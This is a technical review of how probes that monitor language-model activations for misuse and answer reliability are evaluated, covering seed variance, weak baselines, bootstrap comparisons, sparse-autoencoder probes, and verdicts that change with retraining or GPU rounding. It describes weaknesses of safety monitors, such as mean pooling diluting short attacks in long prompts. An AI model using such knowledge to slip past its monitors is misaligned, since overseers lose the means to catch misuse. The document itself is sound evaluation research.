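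Training gradually adjusts a probe's weights to reduce its error on the training data. For a non-linear probe, the error can have several local minima, where any small change to the weights increases the error. The starting weights determine which minimum the probe reaches. Probes at two different minima may fit the short training prompts equally well but give different results on a million-token prompt.

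A regularised linear probe should not have this problem. If it averages over tokens, training minimises

$$J(w,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\ell_i(w\cdot \bar{x}_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean activation vector of prompt $i$ and the label $\ell_i$ is 1 for an attack and −1 otherwise. The first term is convex, which means it has no separate valleys, and the penalty makes the function curve upwards in every direction of $w$. With both kinds of label in the data, there is a single minimum, and training that runs for long enough reaches it from any start.

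The linear probes in the study still varied between seeds, possibly because training stopped before they reached the minimum, with some of their random starting weights still in place. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe for 1,000 steps using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step, so a weight could move only about 0.1 in total. The penalty, set to 0.003, also had little effect, shrinking the starting weights by about 0.03% over the whole run.

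Random starting weights that remain after training can make a probe much less accurate on other data, even if they barely affect its accuracy on the training data. Suppose the training prompts are all short, and an activation is always zero for short prompts but large for long ones. Its weight doesn't affect the training error, so training leaves it close to its random starting value, which affects the score of every long prompt.

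One of the linear probes pools with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight, instead of a plain mean. If such a probe takes the maximum of its averages during training, the error function is no longer convex, so different starting weights can lead to different minima even with unlimited training.

Much of a linear probe's variation can come from its training setup, as an example from medicine shows. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) re-examined linear probes that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings. In one model, the original code read the wrong layer and left on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Fixing both errors raised the AUROC from about 0.65 to 0.92 and cut the standard error across five seeds from 0.005 to 0.0004.

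Fixing the seed removes the variation between runs but doesn't show how large it was. Khatri retrained 864 probes with the same seed and reproduced every score exactly, but did not measure how much the scores would change with other seeds.

### How much the seed mattered

For each design, Kramár and colleagues picked the seed with the lowest error on the validation data and compared its test error with that of the median seed. The table gives test errors as fractions, so 0.026 is 2.6%. The last column shows the lowest test error among the 100 seeds, but nobody could pick that seed without looking at the test results.

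| Design | Median seed | Best seed on validation | Best seed on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Rolling attention with 20 heads, scored with MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
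| Linear, exponential moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Choosing the seed on validation data reduced test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across the ten designs compared. Two MultiMax designs, with reductions of 0.031 and 0.023, account for most of the mean reduction. For the linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed.

Kramár and colleagues compare these gains with the gap between designs. They report an error of 0.025 at the median seed for the best design and 0.064 for the linear probe with mean pooling. That gap is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, but only about five times the average gain. (The lowest median in their appendix is 0.027, which makes little difference.) They advise putting more effort into finding a good design than into trying more seeds, though they still recommend training several.

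The advice is sound for choosing between the selected probe and a linear probe with mean pooling, whose best seed scored 0.061. It is less useful for choosing among the better designs, whose medians differ by no more than the variation between seeds. Plain attention has a much worse median than the selected probe, but its best seed beats the selected probe's best seed. Picking each design's best run on the test data would therefore have changed the ranking as well as inflated the scores.

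Choosing the seed using test data would have reduced error by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.008 using validation data. Kramár and colleagues suspect that a better mix of validation data would narrow this gap. Their validation and test sets deliberately contain different kinds of harmless prompts, so a seed that does well on one may not do well on the other.

### A weak baseline on the auxiliary datasets

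Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on public datasets about topics such as ethics, truthfulness and news, using activations from Gemma 2 9B and again 100 seeds. The best seed beat the median seed by 0.011 AUROC on average. They chose these seeds using the test data, so choosing by validation would gain at most this much. At the median seed, the attention probe scored 0.933 and the linear probe 0.824. This gap of 0.109 is about ten times the gain from choosing the best seed over the median one.

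The probes' design probably explains little of this gap. In another summary of the same experiments, the best probes have a median AUROC of 0.975 and the linear probe 0.814. Ordinary logistic regression, also a linear method, reached 0.944 in earlier work by other researchers. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the study's linear probe scored 0.67, while logistic regression scored 0.99.

Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Replacing their linear probe with the logistic regression shrinks the lead of the best designs from 0.161 to 0.031. The remaining lead is roughly three times the gain from seed selection, but it is only a rough estimate of what the better design adds, because the earlier work may have differed in other ways too. The linear probe gained more from seed selection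 (0.014) than any other design, although a linear probe trained to convergence would have gained nothing.

The linear probes for cyber misuse were trained with the same settings, and no result is reported for a fully converged logistic regression on those data. Some of the 3.54-point lead there could therefore come from training too. Training is unlikely to explain the failure on long prompts, because averaging dilutes a short attack however well the weights fit.

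### The best-of-100 bootstrap

Kramár and colleagues test whether one design reliably beats another by estimating how often it would win if the whole procedure were repeated. Each repeat would train 100 seeds of each design, keep the seed with the lowest validation error for each, and compare the two on the test data. Doing this thousands of times would take a lot of compute, so they use a bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling the old. For each design, they draw 100 results at random from the 100 they already have, allowing repeats, and take the test error of the result with the lowest validation error. The fraction of resamples in which design A has the lower test error estimates the probability that A would win.

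The selected probe beat both linear baselines in every resample and the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the final AlphaEvolve design in 51% of resamples and the version of itself scored with MultiMax in 48%. Two teams that each repeated the full procedure would therefore disagree about half the time on which probe won in either of the last two comparisons.

The bootstrap relies on fewer probes than the number 100 suggests. Rank the $N$ seeds of a design by validation error. The seed with rank $r$ wins a resample of $k$ draws if at least one draw has that rank and none has a better one, which happens with probability

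$$p_r=\left(1-\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{k}-\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

With $N=k=100$, the top seed wins 63% of resamples, the second 23% and the third 8.5%. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the test errors of three probes per design, which together win about 95% of that design's resamples. The result against the linear probe with mean pooling still holds, because none of that probe's seeds did well. But a figure such as 99.6% is less precise than it looks, because a fresh set of 100 seeds could have a different top three.

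The resampling also leaves the test set unchanged, so it estimates how often a design would win on these prompts, not on new ones. Even if the average is stable across seeds, two seeds may flag different requests.

### Error weights, training data and layer

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed the weight once, to 5, after finding that the probes missed far too many attacks, and they report both versions.

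| Classifier | Weighted error, final weights (50, 5, 2) | Weighted error, earlier weights (50, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% |

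The lead over the linear probe holds with both sets of weights, but the comparison with language models depends on which set is used. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error with the final weights and ranks eighth with the earlier ones. Plain attention rises from ninth to third, although it misses 92% of long attacks at its new threshold. Neither column supports the claim in the paper's text that the MultiMax-scored probe outperforms all the language models.

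The reversal comes partly from giving each probe a new threshold when the weights change, while the language models keep the same prompt and therefore the same errors. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts and found that reducing false alarms meant missing more attacks, much as with a threshold, and no prompt beat the original on both. A stricter or more lenient prompt for each set of weights might have made the language models look better.

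Adding long prompts to the training set can substitute for changing the probe's design. When Kramár and colleagues did this, a plain attention probe missed 1.34% of long attacks instead of 87.88%, and its weighted error fell to 2.38%, below the selected probe's 2.64%. However, training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe's advantage is therefore that it works without the expensive data, and a team that can afford that data may not need the selected design.

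The Gemini study never varied the layer its probes used. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, searched three layers for each of six probe designs on Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI. Layer 26 performed best on validation data for some designs and layer 30 for others, so a study that uses one layer for every design can favour one of them by accident. We can't tell whether that happened here without a layer search on Gemini.

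The ranking of probe designs also changed on Beam. Alfano and colleagues measured AUROC only at false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. A probe that scores each token separately got 0.835 at finding the harmful passages in a conversation, and an attention probe got 0.786. At flagging whole conversations, they got 0.939 and 0.930, a gap of about one standard error. The labels, training data and model all differ from the Gemini study's, so these scores don't contradict the earlier result, but they are a reason not to assume that attention pooling is generally better.

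### Error bars that measure different things

The Gemini study's main chart has 95% error bars for both probes and language models, but the bars measure different kinds of variation. A probe's bar shows how much the test error would vary if someone trained another 100 seeds and picked the best on validation data. The bar for a language model, which has no seed and ran once at temperature zero, shows how much the error would vary with a new sample of test prompts. This makes any overlap or gap between the two kinds of bar hard to interpret.

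The probes' results also depend on which examples happen to be in the test set. The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, with a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points by the study's formula for language models. Most of that standard error comes from 812 long harmless prompts, because false alarms on ordinary traffic are weighted heavily. One extra false alarm among these prompts raises the weighted error by 0.054 points, so two would raise it by as much as the gap between the selected probe and the final AlphaEvolve design.

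Alfano and colleagues instead kept each trained probe fixed and resampled groups of related test conversations, so their error bars reflect chance variation in the test data but not in training. A full error bar for a probe would include both, which could be done by drawing new sets of seeds and test prompts in every resample.

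## New probing methods against simple baselines

In the Gemini study, the best probe designs lost most of their lead on public datasets when ordinary logistic regression replaced a poorly trained linear probe as the baseline. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a new method appears to be an improvement. Unlike the choice of seed, this choice is rarely arbitrary. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, it is usually type N (non-equivalence), because a strong baseline is a better test than a weak one, and averaging results over both would overstate the new method's advantage.

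Researchers have made conflicting claims about probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable and probes built on sparse autoencoders. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in baselines and test data.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

An uncertainty probe reads a model's activations as the model answers a question and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. An operator could use this estimate to decide which answers a person should check. Sequence probability is a simpler signal that needs no probe or training. It is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer, and a low value suggests that the model was unsure.

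Some papers report that uncertainty probes work well on new kinds of question, while others report that they fail. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a test framework called ProbeDrift to find out why these results differ. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of their test datasets have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have long answers, averaging about 38. For most tests, they measured the correctness of answers with AlignScore, a small language model that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference answer.

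Their metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the remaining answers improve as someone discards the most uncertain ones. Let $A$ be the average correctness of the remaining answers, averaged over every stage of discarding. Then

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

where the oracle always discards the worst remaining answer. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0, and a ranking worse than chance scores below 0.

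Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and the probe ranks them from most to least uncertain as wrong, right, wrong, right. Half the answers are right before any are discarded, and discarding the one, two and three most uncertain leaves 67%, 50% and 100% right. The mean of these four accuracies, $A_{\text{probe}}$, is 0.667. The oracle discards both wrong answers first and averages 0.792, while random discarding averages 0.5. The PRR is therefore 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so scores on the two metrics are not comparable.

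### Five distances from the training data

Stacey and colleagues trained each probe on 1,800 examples but varied where the examples came from. The table gives the average PRR on short answers from Llama. HUQ-SATMD combines sequence probability with a probe based on Mahalanobis distance.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Top-layer probe | HUQ-SATMD | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
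| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beat sequence probability by 0.06 on familiar data but lost to it by 0.11 in the nearest shifted setting, where the training data came from nine other datasets. The top-layer probe never beat sequence probability. Of the existing methods Stacey and colleagues tested on short answers, only HUQ-SATMD beat sequence probability in any shifted setting, and only on Llama, by 0.02. The probe may have contributed little to that gain, because HUQ-SATMD is a hybrid designed to rely on sequence probability for inputs that look familiar. On Gemma, sequence probability scored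 0.64, higher than the middle-layer probe's 0.58 on familiar data.

The five settings don't form a clean scale of difficulty. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on a single dataset for the same task than after training on a different task. For the short-answer tests, that dataset was MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including topic, answer length and the variety of the training data.

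The result also depends on which simple signal is the baseline. Perplexity, which adjusts sequence probability for answer length, scored only 0.45 on the same short answers from Llama. The middle-layer probe would still have beaten perplexity by 0.01 in the nearest shifted setting. Stacey and colleagues used sequence probability because it did best on average among nine signals that need no training. Choosing it by its test scores favours the baseline slightly, but another of the nine scored almost the same on both models, so its strength is probably not due to luck.

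Stacey and colleagues' main results come from a single seed, but they also retrained the middle-layer and top-layer probes for Llama with five seeds. When the probes were trained on a different task and tested on SciQ, a set of science questions, the middle layer led by 0.68 with the original seed and by an average of 0.31 over five seeds. The standard deviations for the two probes were 0.10 and 0.18. The average lead is more than three standard errors, so the middle layer's advantage is probably real, but it is about half the lead found with the original seed.

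Averaging over three datasets makes the scores steadier. After averaging, the middle-layer probe's standard deviation was 0.01 on familiar data, 0.03 in the nearest shifted setting and 0.05 after training on a different task. These figures support the general decline in performance, but they give weaker support for small differences between methods in the harder settings, especially since the check did not include the other probing methods.

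### Choices that matter only on new data

The next table shows how two choices affected a simple neural-network probe. The scores are averages over six language models and three datasets.

| Layer and tokens read | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, mean over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, mean over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
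| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

These choices change the score by 0.02 to 0.04 on data from the training distribution, but by 0.12 to 0.15 after training on a different task. Validation data from the training distribution therefore gives a researcher little basis for choosing a layer, and the chosen layer could easily do badly on other data. The middle layer is not always best either, since later layers did better for Qwen 2.5 3B.

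This helps explain how competent teams reached opposite conclusions. HUQ-SATMD lost no performance on Llama when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, but it did worse than chance when it was trained on only one other dataset. Its inventors used a test of the first kind.

The choice of layer also affects the baseline's score. Papers often compare new methods with a probe on the final layer. In the nearest shifted setting on Llama, a new method with a PRR of 0.35 would score 0.09 above that probe but 0.11 below the middle-layer version.

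More elaborate probe architectures made little difference. When Stacey and colleagues gave a transformer-based probe the same middle-layer activations as the simple network, it scored 0.26 in the nearest shifted setting, compared with the simple network's 0.29. Linear probes scored 0.24 when trained by gradient descent and 0.12 when fitted exactly by least squares. Stopping gradient descent early may have helped by keeping the probe from memorising its training data, although early stopping seems to have hurt the linear probe in the Gemini study.

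Stacey and colleagues used these results to design a hybrid of their own, which relies less on the probe as inputs become less familiar. Let $R$ be an input's rank by Mahalanobis distance among the training examples, from 0 for the nearest to 1 for the farthest. The weight on sequence probability is

$$w=\min(R+0.5,\;1),$$

and the middle-layer probe gets the rest. On Llama's short answers, this hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 in the nearest shifted setting, beating sequence probability in both. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. Its large lead over older hybrids there comes from giving up on the probe. On Gemma, it scored 0.61 in the nearest shifted setting, slightly below the baseline's 0.64.

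### Long answers and the choice of scoring function

Sequence probability does not work as a fallback for long answers, where it scores −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. The middle-layer probe scores 0.32 on familiar data with both models, but only 0.03 and 0.01 in the nearest shifted setting. All these scores use AlignScore to measure correctness, and a different measure can change the conclusion.

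The table shows how middle-layer probes on Llama scored on PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, when Stacey and colleagues replaced AlignScore with an LLM judge (GPT-5) in training, testing or both.

| Correctness in training | Correctness in testing | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | LLM judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
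| LLM judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge | LLM judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A team using AlignScore throughout would conclude that the probe fails on new datasets, while a team using the judge throughout would find that the probe keeps about two-thirds of its performance on a different task. On familiar data, the probe trained on the judge's labels has a PRR of 0.69 or −0.08, depending only on which method scores the answers. Changing the training labels had much less effect for short answers.

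AlignScore and the judge evidently measure different things. On PubmedQA, the model sometimes answered just "yes" or "no", and AlignScore tended to rate those answers low. A probe trained on AlignScore could therefore learn to recognise bare answers as well as wrong ones. One of the researchers compared both measures with their own preferences on 50 pairs of news summaries. The judge agreed with the researcher more often, but the margins of error overlapped. That check did not cover PubmedQA, so it can't establish which row of the table is more reliable.

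### Baselines that papers leave out

Stacey and colleagues also surveyed 16 papers on probing published since 2024. Thirteen tested their probes under distribution shift, on data unlike the training data. Of these, eight had no strong supervised baseline (a simple probe on a layer other than the first or last), and six had no baseline based on the model's own token probabilities. In seven papers, the proposed method beat every baseline on average under shift. None of those seven included both kinds of baseline, and the only paper that did include both didn't claim this result.

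All seven claims could still be correct despite this pattern. One of them concerns probes for high-stakes conversations, and the sequence probability of a model's answer has no obvious connection to whether a conversation is high-stakes. For probes that predict correctness, though, sequence probability is easy to compute and hard to beat on short answers, so readers of a paper that omits it cannot tell whether the probe is worth training.

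### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form. It turns a few thousand activations into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. If $x$ is the vector of activations and $z$ the vector of latents, a common version computes

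$$z=f(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d z+b_d$$

and learns the weights that minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The function $f$ sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises large latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms.

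An SAE probe is a classifier that reads latents instead of activations. It could work better when labelled examples are scarce, because a probe with 16 meaningful inputs is less able to memorise noise than one with thousands of inputs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported early results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, but asked readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague might present at a lab meeting.

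*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks include deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a person wrote a text. Only a few, such as detecting toxic messages, resemble the work of a safety monitor.

For each task, they selected the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers that read the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

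### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. They call their test the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner has a set of methods $B$, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and uses it on the test data. Now add a set of SAE probes $S$ and repeat the procedure. The value of the SAE probes is

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(B\cup S)-\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(B),$$

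where each term is the test score of the method that did best on validation. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02. With this rule, nobody can make a method look useful by picking its luckiest test results.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions in which they expected SAE probes to do better:

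- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data, with changes such as translating the test prompts into another language.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the four conditions. For the last two, the validation data would be misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe often performed worse than logistic regression on shifted data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but scored 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all.

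The test also involved arbitrary choices. Kantamneni and colleagues added several SAE probes to the candidate methods at once, which gave SAE probes more chances to score best on validation by luck and then do worse on test data. With very little data, many methods had perfect validation scores, and ties went to the SAE probe. The researchers also used the layer where the baselines did best, although they chose the SAEs partly by test scores too. These choices probably don't explain the negative result, because SAE probes also lost when the researchers compared the best probe of each kind directly, and the main findings held on Llama 3.1 8B.

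### How an early gain shrank

According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the slight advantage of SAE probes in Anthropic's early results came from one synthetic dataset about bioweapons. For the SAE probe, Bricken and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, and they did the same with each raw activation for the baseline. Individual activations seldom correspond to a concept, so their maximums may mean little. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly.

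They reproduced the apparent gain in three steps. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes read all the tokens and the baselines still read only the last, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. Finally, they used an attention probe so that the baselines could read all the tokens too, and chose between the last-token and all-token versions on validation data. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%.

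The percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a random sample of 60. Either way, the winning method changed on only a few datasets at each step. The experiment still clearly shows how an unequal comparison can produce a gain, because much of the apparent SAE advantage came from using more of the prompt.

SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, but logistic regression found the same kind of error. An SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, contained many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked. On the examples where the vote contradicted CoLA, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent presumably did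 somewhat worse on the other examples.

### The case for SAE probes

The main contrary evidence comes from tasks closer to safety monitoring. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested SAE probes on detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, converted the totals to 0 or 1, and used every latent instead of selecting a few. These probes often beat both baselines, a probe on the last token's activations and a classifier based on word counts.

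Kantamneni and colleagues object that the activation baseline again read only one token. They also found that converting latents to 0 or 1 made their own SAE probes worse, but they kept 128 latents and used maximums instead of sums, so they did not repeat the experiment exactly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that the choice of baseline matters but may not explain the whole disagreement. Settling it would require both sides to use the same models, data, latents and classifier. Gallifant and colleagues' recipe might still beat a strong baseline on safety tasks.

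Researchers can use artificial data to check whether the problem lies in the datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated activations from known features and tested how well different methods detected each one. Ordinary supervised probes reached an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. However, the supervised probes learned from two million labelled activations and the test covered only the most common features, so the result is weak evidence about the small datasets where SAEs might help.

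Another baseline tests whether the SAE's training contributes anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. They then classified texts using the single best latent, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. At one sparsity setting, a fully trained SAE scored 0.70, as did one with a random decoder, the part that reconstructs the activations. An SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. The random encoder is the stricter test because the encoder determines when each latent responds. The SAE with the random encoder still achieved three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any concept by chance.

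Better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could still change this conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released over about 14 months and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced a design that first learns a linear transformation of the activations, then represents the result using the directions that match it best. The paper says that improved SAEs, including its own, have addressed the earlier objections.

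Their results only partly support this. On SAEBench, a standard benchmark with 36 probing tasks drawn from eight datasets, the new SAEs beat the others they tested on Gemma 2 2B. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the new SAEs were only marginally better than the others. In one comparison of SAEs with more latents, an older design called Matryoshka matched the new SAEs at layer 12 and beat them at layer 20. Reporting only the SAEBench results would have made the advance look much clearer.

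Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also compare their SAEs with raw activations, but allow each probe only a small number of inputs. This limit is reasonable for measuring how neatly a representation isolates a concept. However, it weakens raw activations as a baseline for monitoring, because an operator of Gemma 2 2B can give a probe all 2,304 of them.

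## When the average holds but individual verdicts change

Every comparison so far has used a score averaged over many test cases, such as an AUROC or an error rate. A user flagged by a monitor is affected by the verdict on one case, which can change while the average stays the same. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give different verdicts on the same case. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that people in industry usually call this churn.

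### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose two monitors each classify the same 100 conversations as harmful or harmless, and each gets 90 right. How often they disagree depends on how many of their ten errors fall on the same conversations.

| Shared errors | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
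| 0 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the errors were independent, the monitors would share about one and disagree on 18 conversations. In general, if the error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$ and both monitors are wrong on a fraction $s$ of cases, they disagree on

$$e_A+e_B-2s.$$

The share of cases on which two monitors disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is only 2% if each is 99% accurate. This fits *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which found that medical models with higher capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate.

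Comparing more monitors reveals more conflicts. If ten monitors each misjudge a different ten of 100 conversations, any two monitors disagree on only 20 conversations, but the ten as a group disagree on all 100.

### Toxicity classifiers retrained with new seeds

Earlier researchers had found predictive multiplicity in predictions of income and reoffending. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, appear to be the first to show it in content moderation. They compared the eight most downloaded toxicity classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and retrained the best two, 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset and 20 times on Jigsaw. Only the random seed changed between runs, and it set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded the runs that fitted the training data clearly worse than the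 published model and tested the rest on four datasets.

| Training data | Models kept | Posts with any conflicting verdict | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Jigsaw | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues compare the 34.2% to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin. But a fair coin would split the models evenly, and by their own estimate only about 14% of the ToxiGen models dissent on a typical disputed post, roughly 5 against 30. The 8.3% is a better guide to the chance that retraining once will change the verdict on a given post.

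The test data were also very hard for these models. The published ToxiGen classifier was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of the four datasets, and models selected by their fit to the training data may not be equally accurate elsewhere. On ToxiGen's own test posts, where the retrained models averaged 85% accuracy, two models disagreed on 6.8% of posts. By the formula above, they shared about 11.6 of their 15 errors per 100 posts, so a new seed would not fix most of the errors.

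Verdicts conflicted more often for posts targeting some groups than others. With the ToxiGen models, 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people got conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist posts. Elsewhere the paper gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist ones. With the Jigsaw models, the rate for racist posts was more than twice the rate for misogynist or misandrist posts. These figures suggest that some groups get less consistent protection, possibly because posts about them are harder to classify. They don't show whose posts a platform would wrongly remove, because the posts are grouped by target rather than by author.

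The models gave conflicting verdicts more often on posts whose toxicity human annotators disagreed about. But the models also conflicted on many posts where the annotators were unanimous, so ambiguous posts can't fully explain the conflicts.

Later moderation studies examined other causes of conflicting verdicts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers, all with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95 on a standard test. Changing only the group named in a hateful sentence reversed the verdict for 0.9% to 10.5% of sentence templates, depending on the model. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applying the social network Bluesky's written policy usually agreed. When they differed, one often labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe. Such differences concern what the policy means, so choosing a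 new seed wouldn't settle them.

### How rounding changes the text and then the verdict

A monitor's verdict can also change without retraining, because the computer running the model rounds numbers. Suppose a number format keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU processes several requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The activations for one user's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

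Khatri measured how this affects probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The experiment varied the batch size (4, 8 or 16) and the number format. The fp32 format uses 32 bits per number, while fp16 and bf16 use 16, and bf16 rounds about eight times more coarsely than fp16. The results cover 768 probes and leave out another 96 because Gemma's activations were too large for fp16 to store.

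When a probe read the last token of the prompt, changing these settings never shifted its accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed, about one in 1,300. In fp32, changing the batch size alone didn't change any of 201,960 verdicts, whether the probe read the prompt or the reply.

Replies change more easily. At each step, a language model scores more than 100,000 possible tokens, and in this experiment it always picked the highest-scoring one. If the top two are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one it picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first token of 2.1% of replies, and 25% of replies differed at the twentieth token.

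The next table pools the results from all the changes of batch size and format. The middle columns separate texts whose replies matched at every checked token from texts whose replies differed at one or more.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed | Changed, same reply | Changed, different reply | Average shift in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
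| 5th of reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th of reply | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th of reply | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

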